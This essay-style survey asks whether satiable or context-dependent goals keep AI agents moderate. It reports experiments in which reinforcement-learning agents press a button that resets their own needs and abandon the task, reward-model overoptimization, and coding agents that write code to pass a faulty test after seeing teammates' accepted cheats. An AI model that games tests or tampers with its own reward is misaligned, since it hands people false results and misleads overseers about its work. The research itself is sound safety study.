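Researchers can give an artificial agent new goals or much greater abilities, and can retrain it with only one thing changed, which they can't do with the baker to see whether she opens a second shop. Some have built agents whose needs can be satisfied, and others have compared weaker and stronger models on the same test.

### Reward for reducing a need

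Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. In the homeostatic version, the agent earns reward by reducing one or more built-in needs, such as a simulated hunger, that grow over time. Its designers combine these needs into a single number, the drive, and the reward for each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it.

Suppose an agent has one need and its drive is the square of that need.

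| What happens | Need afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
| The need grows | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| The agent eats | 0.1 | 0.01 | +0.35 |
| The need grows | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| The agent eats | 0 | 0 | +0.09 |

The four rewards add up to 0.25, which is the starting drive minus the final drive. The values in between cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. The drive can't fall below zero, so the agent can't earn more than 0.25 in total, however long it runs.

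The cap limits the agent's reward, but not how much it eats. An agent that ate once a day for a thousand years would eat 365,000 meals and still earn no more than 0.25. But it would gain nothing by eating when it was already full, so it doesn't fit the theorem about neglected attributes, which assumes an agent that always wants more.

Some researchers propose homeostatic goals as safer for AI systems because such goals give an agent less reason to do anything extreme. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether an agent with such a reward keeps doing the job its designer intended.

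### An agent that can reset its own needs

Metoyer used two tasks in small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent earns up to 1 point for finishing, and less if it is slow. It also had three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors, which encouraged it to take the steps of the task. Each need began at 0.5, so the starting drive was 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, the most reward the agent could get from satisfying its needs.

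In some runs, Metoyer added a button that set all three needs to zero but did not help with the task. Pressing it is a form of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal. Each run trained a new agent for two million steps with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward than expected.

Agents learned DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, the number of successful runs fell from 20 out of 20 to none.

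The reward favoured finishing the task. An agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.75, whereas one that presses the button once and then finishes DoorKey in 17 steps, a typical shortest route, earns about 1.7. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and in every one found a way to finish that earned more than 0.75. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts, less than half of what the best routes would have earned. A perfect planner would have used the button once or twice and then finished the task.

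The agents had not learned to just press the button either. When their needs grew slowly, they pressed it less often than an agent choosing at random would. They mostly acted almost at random, usually picking up the key but opening the door in only about one episode in six. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that the button made random behaviour too rewarding. An agent that picks among seven actions at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs near zero and earns it nearly all of the 0.75. The frequent relief may then make it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs but seldom learned from this.

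The table compares versions of DoorKey, with 20 runs of each.

| What the agent was given | Runs that learned the task | Median button presses per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 11 | no button |
| Needs as well | 20 | no button |
| Needs and a free button | 1 | 39 |
| Needs and a button that costs 0.01 | 3 | 27 |
| Needs and a button that costs 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Needs and a button that costs 1 | 20 | 0 |

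Giving the agent needs helped as long as it had to satisfy them by acting in the world. Metoyer attributes this to the first reward for each step of the task, since needs that grew back did not make learning any faster. A small penalty for pressing the button also got the agent to do the task again. Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 to be too small and predicted that only 3 of the 20 runs would succeed.

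Even without the button, having several needs did not always keep an agent balanced. In DoorKey, an agent could repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, relieving the same need each time. No runs ended in this habit when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At 1/20, agents with the habit kept one need low but let the other two rise almost to their maximum, and lost more reward than they gained.

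The habit depended on a common training step that rescales the measure of how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. With that step off, all 40 runs with needs learned the task. Agents that instead earned a fixed bonus for every pick-up developed the habit in all 20 runs, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. This is the closest thing here to a direct test of satiation, and it favours the optimist, because a capped reward did not lead to endless repetition under conditions where an uncapped one always did.

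The experiments cover only two simple tasks and one learning algorithm. Metoyer didn't test whether the failure depends on the setting that encourages random exploration, and the software missed some door openings at the start of training because of a flaw. Nine of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses failed.

Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards. In the grid world, pressing the button carried no penalty and did no harm, but a person who could switch off hunger without eating would starve. People can also often foresee such a trap. Turner's claim that reflective agents avoid fooling themselves depends on that foresight, which PPO does not provide. Like the people who earned too many chocolates, the agent failed because it planned poorly, and a more capable agent should have done better.

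### Language models with two needs

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked language models to keep a set of needs in balance, with the needs described in words and numbers. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, on each task in ten runs of 100 steps. At every step the model received the current levels and its reward, then chose how much to consume.

Both models could usually keep one need near its target despite random disturbances. They had much more trouble with two, although the needs were independent and going over the target lowered the reward. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both needs within about 10 points of the target for 41 steps. It then kept adding to the second need even when it was already too high, and finished 227 points over. In another run, it raised the amount it added by 5 at a time, from 15 to 325, and finished almost 11,000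 points over.

A third task had two goods with diminishing returns and a limit of 10 units per step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all 10 into the first good. It ended with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. If both goods had followed agent B's curve, one more unit of the second would have been worth seven times as much as one more of the first.

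In their summary of the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that the models rarely recovered after such a switch. A hint about the need for balance helped a lot with the two goods but did not prevent every failure. The researchers suspect that the models may copy their own recent actions or fall back on a tendency to maximize acquired in training. The steady increases of 5 look more like the continuation of a number series than a sign of growing appetite.

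If copying is the cause, the runs are weak evidence of what a capable agent with several goals would do. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also publish selected examples without failure rates, so it isn't clear how common the failures were. Newer models may not share them. But the pattern is a reason to be wary of judging moderation from short tests, since a model that behaved sensibly for 41 steps could still go to an extreme later.

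People rarely manage their needs as a language model does, because its "hunger" is only a number in its instructions, while a person who overeats feels sick. A closer human comparison is a manager who follows a written brief to keep two figures on target, and who might also repeat last month's order without thinking.

### Pushing harder on a proxy

Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate each answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when this training goes too far. They used one large reward model in place of people's true judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized a language model to score well with the smaller ones.

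The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. When they had the language model write many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed the formula

d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the answers had moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The woman with the step counter had a health benefit of 12x − x²/2, which is the same formula with α = 12 and β = 1/2.

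With larger reward models, the true score peaked higher and later. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at about the same distance from its starting point. So the harm came from optimizing a poor proxy too hard, and it did not begin sooner with a larger language model.

Other results on size are mixed. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained with a method that rewards variety as well as high scores. At a high learning rate, all three soon became overoptimized, and the largest behaved more like the smallest than like the middle one. The same rate works well with a method that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, much as a quantilizer stays near ordinary behaviour. In contrast, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), whose work Metoyer cites, found that more capable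 agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes after a sudden change.

The closest human equivalent of a reward model is a fixed exam or sales target. A person can stop caring about the target, but training keeps optimizing the language model for higher reward until a developer stops it.

### Whether capable models become more coherent

Ruthenis expects capable minds to turn scattered values into one consistent goal. Two studies of language models seem to have opposite results on whether this happens.

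Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers then fitted one utility function to each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. When asked open questions, the largest models named the outcome that their fitted function ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

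*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures models' error over many attempts at the same task and splits it into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as models become steadier. Suppose a small model's error consists of 60 points from bias and 40 from variance, and a large model's consists of 5 from bias and 15 from variance. The large model varies much less between attempts, but its error-incoherence is 75%, compared with 40% for the small one.

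Hägele and colleagues found that a model's errors became less consistent the longer it reasoned or acted, across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Within one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. When the researchers trained models to imitate a simple optimizer, larger models reduced bias faster than variance. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

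Both findings could be true of the same model. It could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still go wrong in different ways on a long task, just as people can know exactly what they want from a house renovation and still make various mistakes carrying it out.

Later work casts doubt on the first finding in particular. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues tested consistency only within a fixed set of outcomes. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes one study in which models at every level of capability often preferred A to B but failed to prefer an improved A to B, and another in which stated preferences did not predict what models did on real tasks. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), six models gave numerical answers about what things were worth, and none passed a joint test of whether the answers came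 from one set of values. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* also questions the second finding, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend in the hot-mess research's raw data.

Even perfect consistency would not show whether a model is moderate, because a consistent goal can have a stopping point. More relevant evidence comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different quantities of the same good. A logarithmic curve often fit the answers very well. Like agent B's wants, such a curve has diminishing returns but no satiation. However, the goods included human lives, and few people would want a model to be satisfied after saving a certain number of them.

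Incoherence is not much comfort to an optimist either. If a system avoids extremes only because its actions are incoherent, it is a weak optimizer, which is the pessimist's explanation for why people avoid them. The weakness may also be correctable. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, although they note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

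They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked humans, animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is evidence of how minds appear to others, and an ant may seem single-minded only because observers know so little about it. Results from experiments on models are also hard to apply to people, because a model can answer the same question a thousand times without remembering its earlier answers. A person would remember, and might change her mind to be consistent.

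### Restraint that depends on teammates

If an agent's values depend on context, a change of context could remove its restraint without making it more capable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with AI coding agents. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told the agent to report the problem if it couldn't finish the task properly.

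When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work that included an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, whose weights and rule against cheating stayed the same.

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both that cheating is permitted and how to do it. Vaid separated the two by changing only the information recorded about the cheat. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Permission therefore had a large effect, but agents often cheated without it once they had seen a method that worked.

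A teammate's warning was most useful before the cheat had been accepted. When the team chat included a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record labelled it as accepted.

The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). The effect evidently came from the conversation, since the model itself had not changed.

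This fits the optimist's view that values depend on context, but it shows why such values may be a poor safeguard. Someone who had only watched these agents work alone would have concluded that they seldom cheat. Similarly, a person who gains power enters new company, where everyone may treat as normal what her old neighbours would have condemned.

Unlike some other models, Claude Opus 5.5 did not change its behavior with its surroundings. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, but tested only one Anthropic model. Vaid also notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

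Vaid compares the results with research in which people broke rules more readily after seeing signs that others had. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models may have learned conformity from the human writing they were trained on. People also have more to lose. A programmer who copies a colleague's cheat can damage a reputation built over years, and her friends outside work may think less of her. The agents in these experiments had no relationships outside the team, and most of them worked on only one or two problems.
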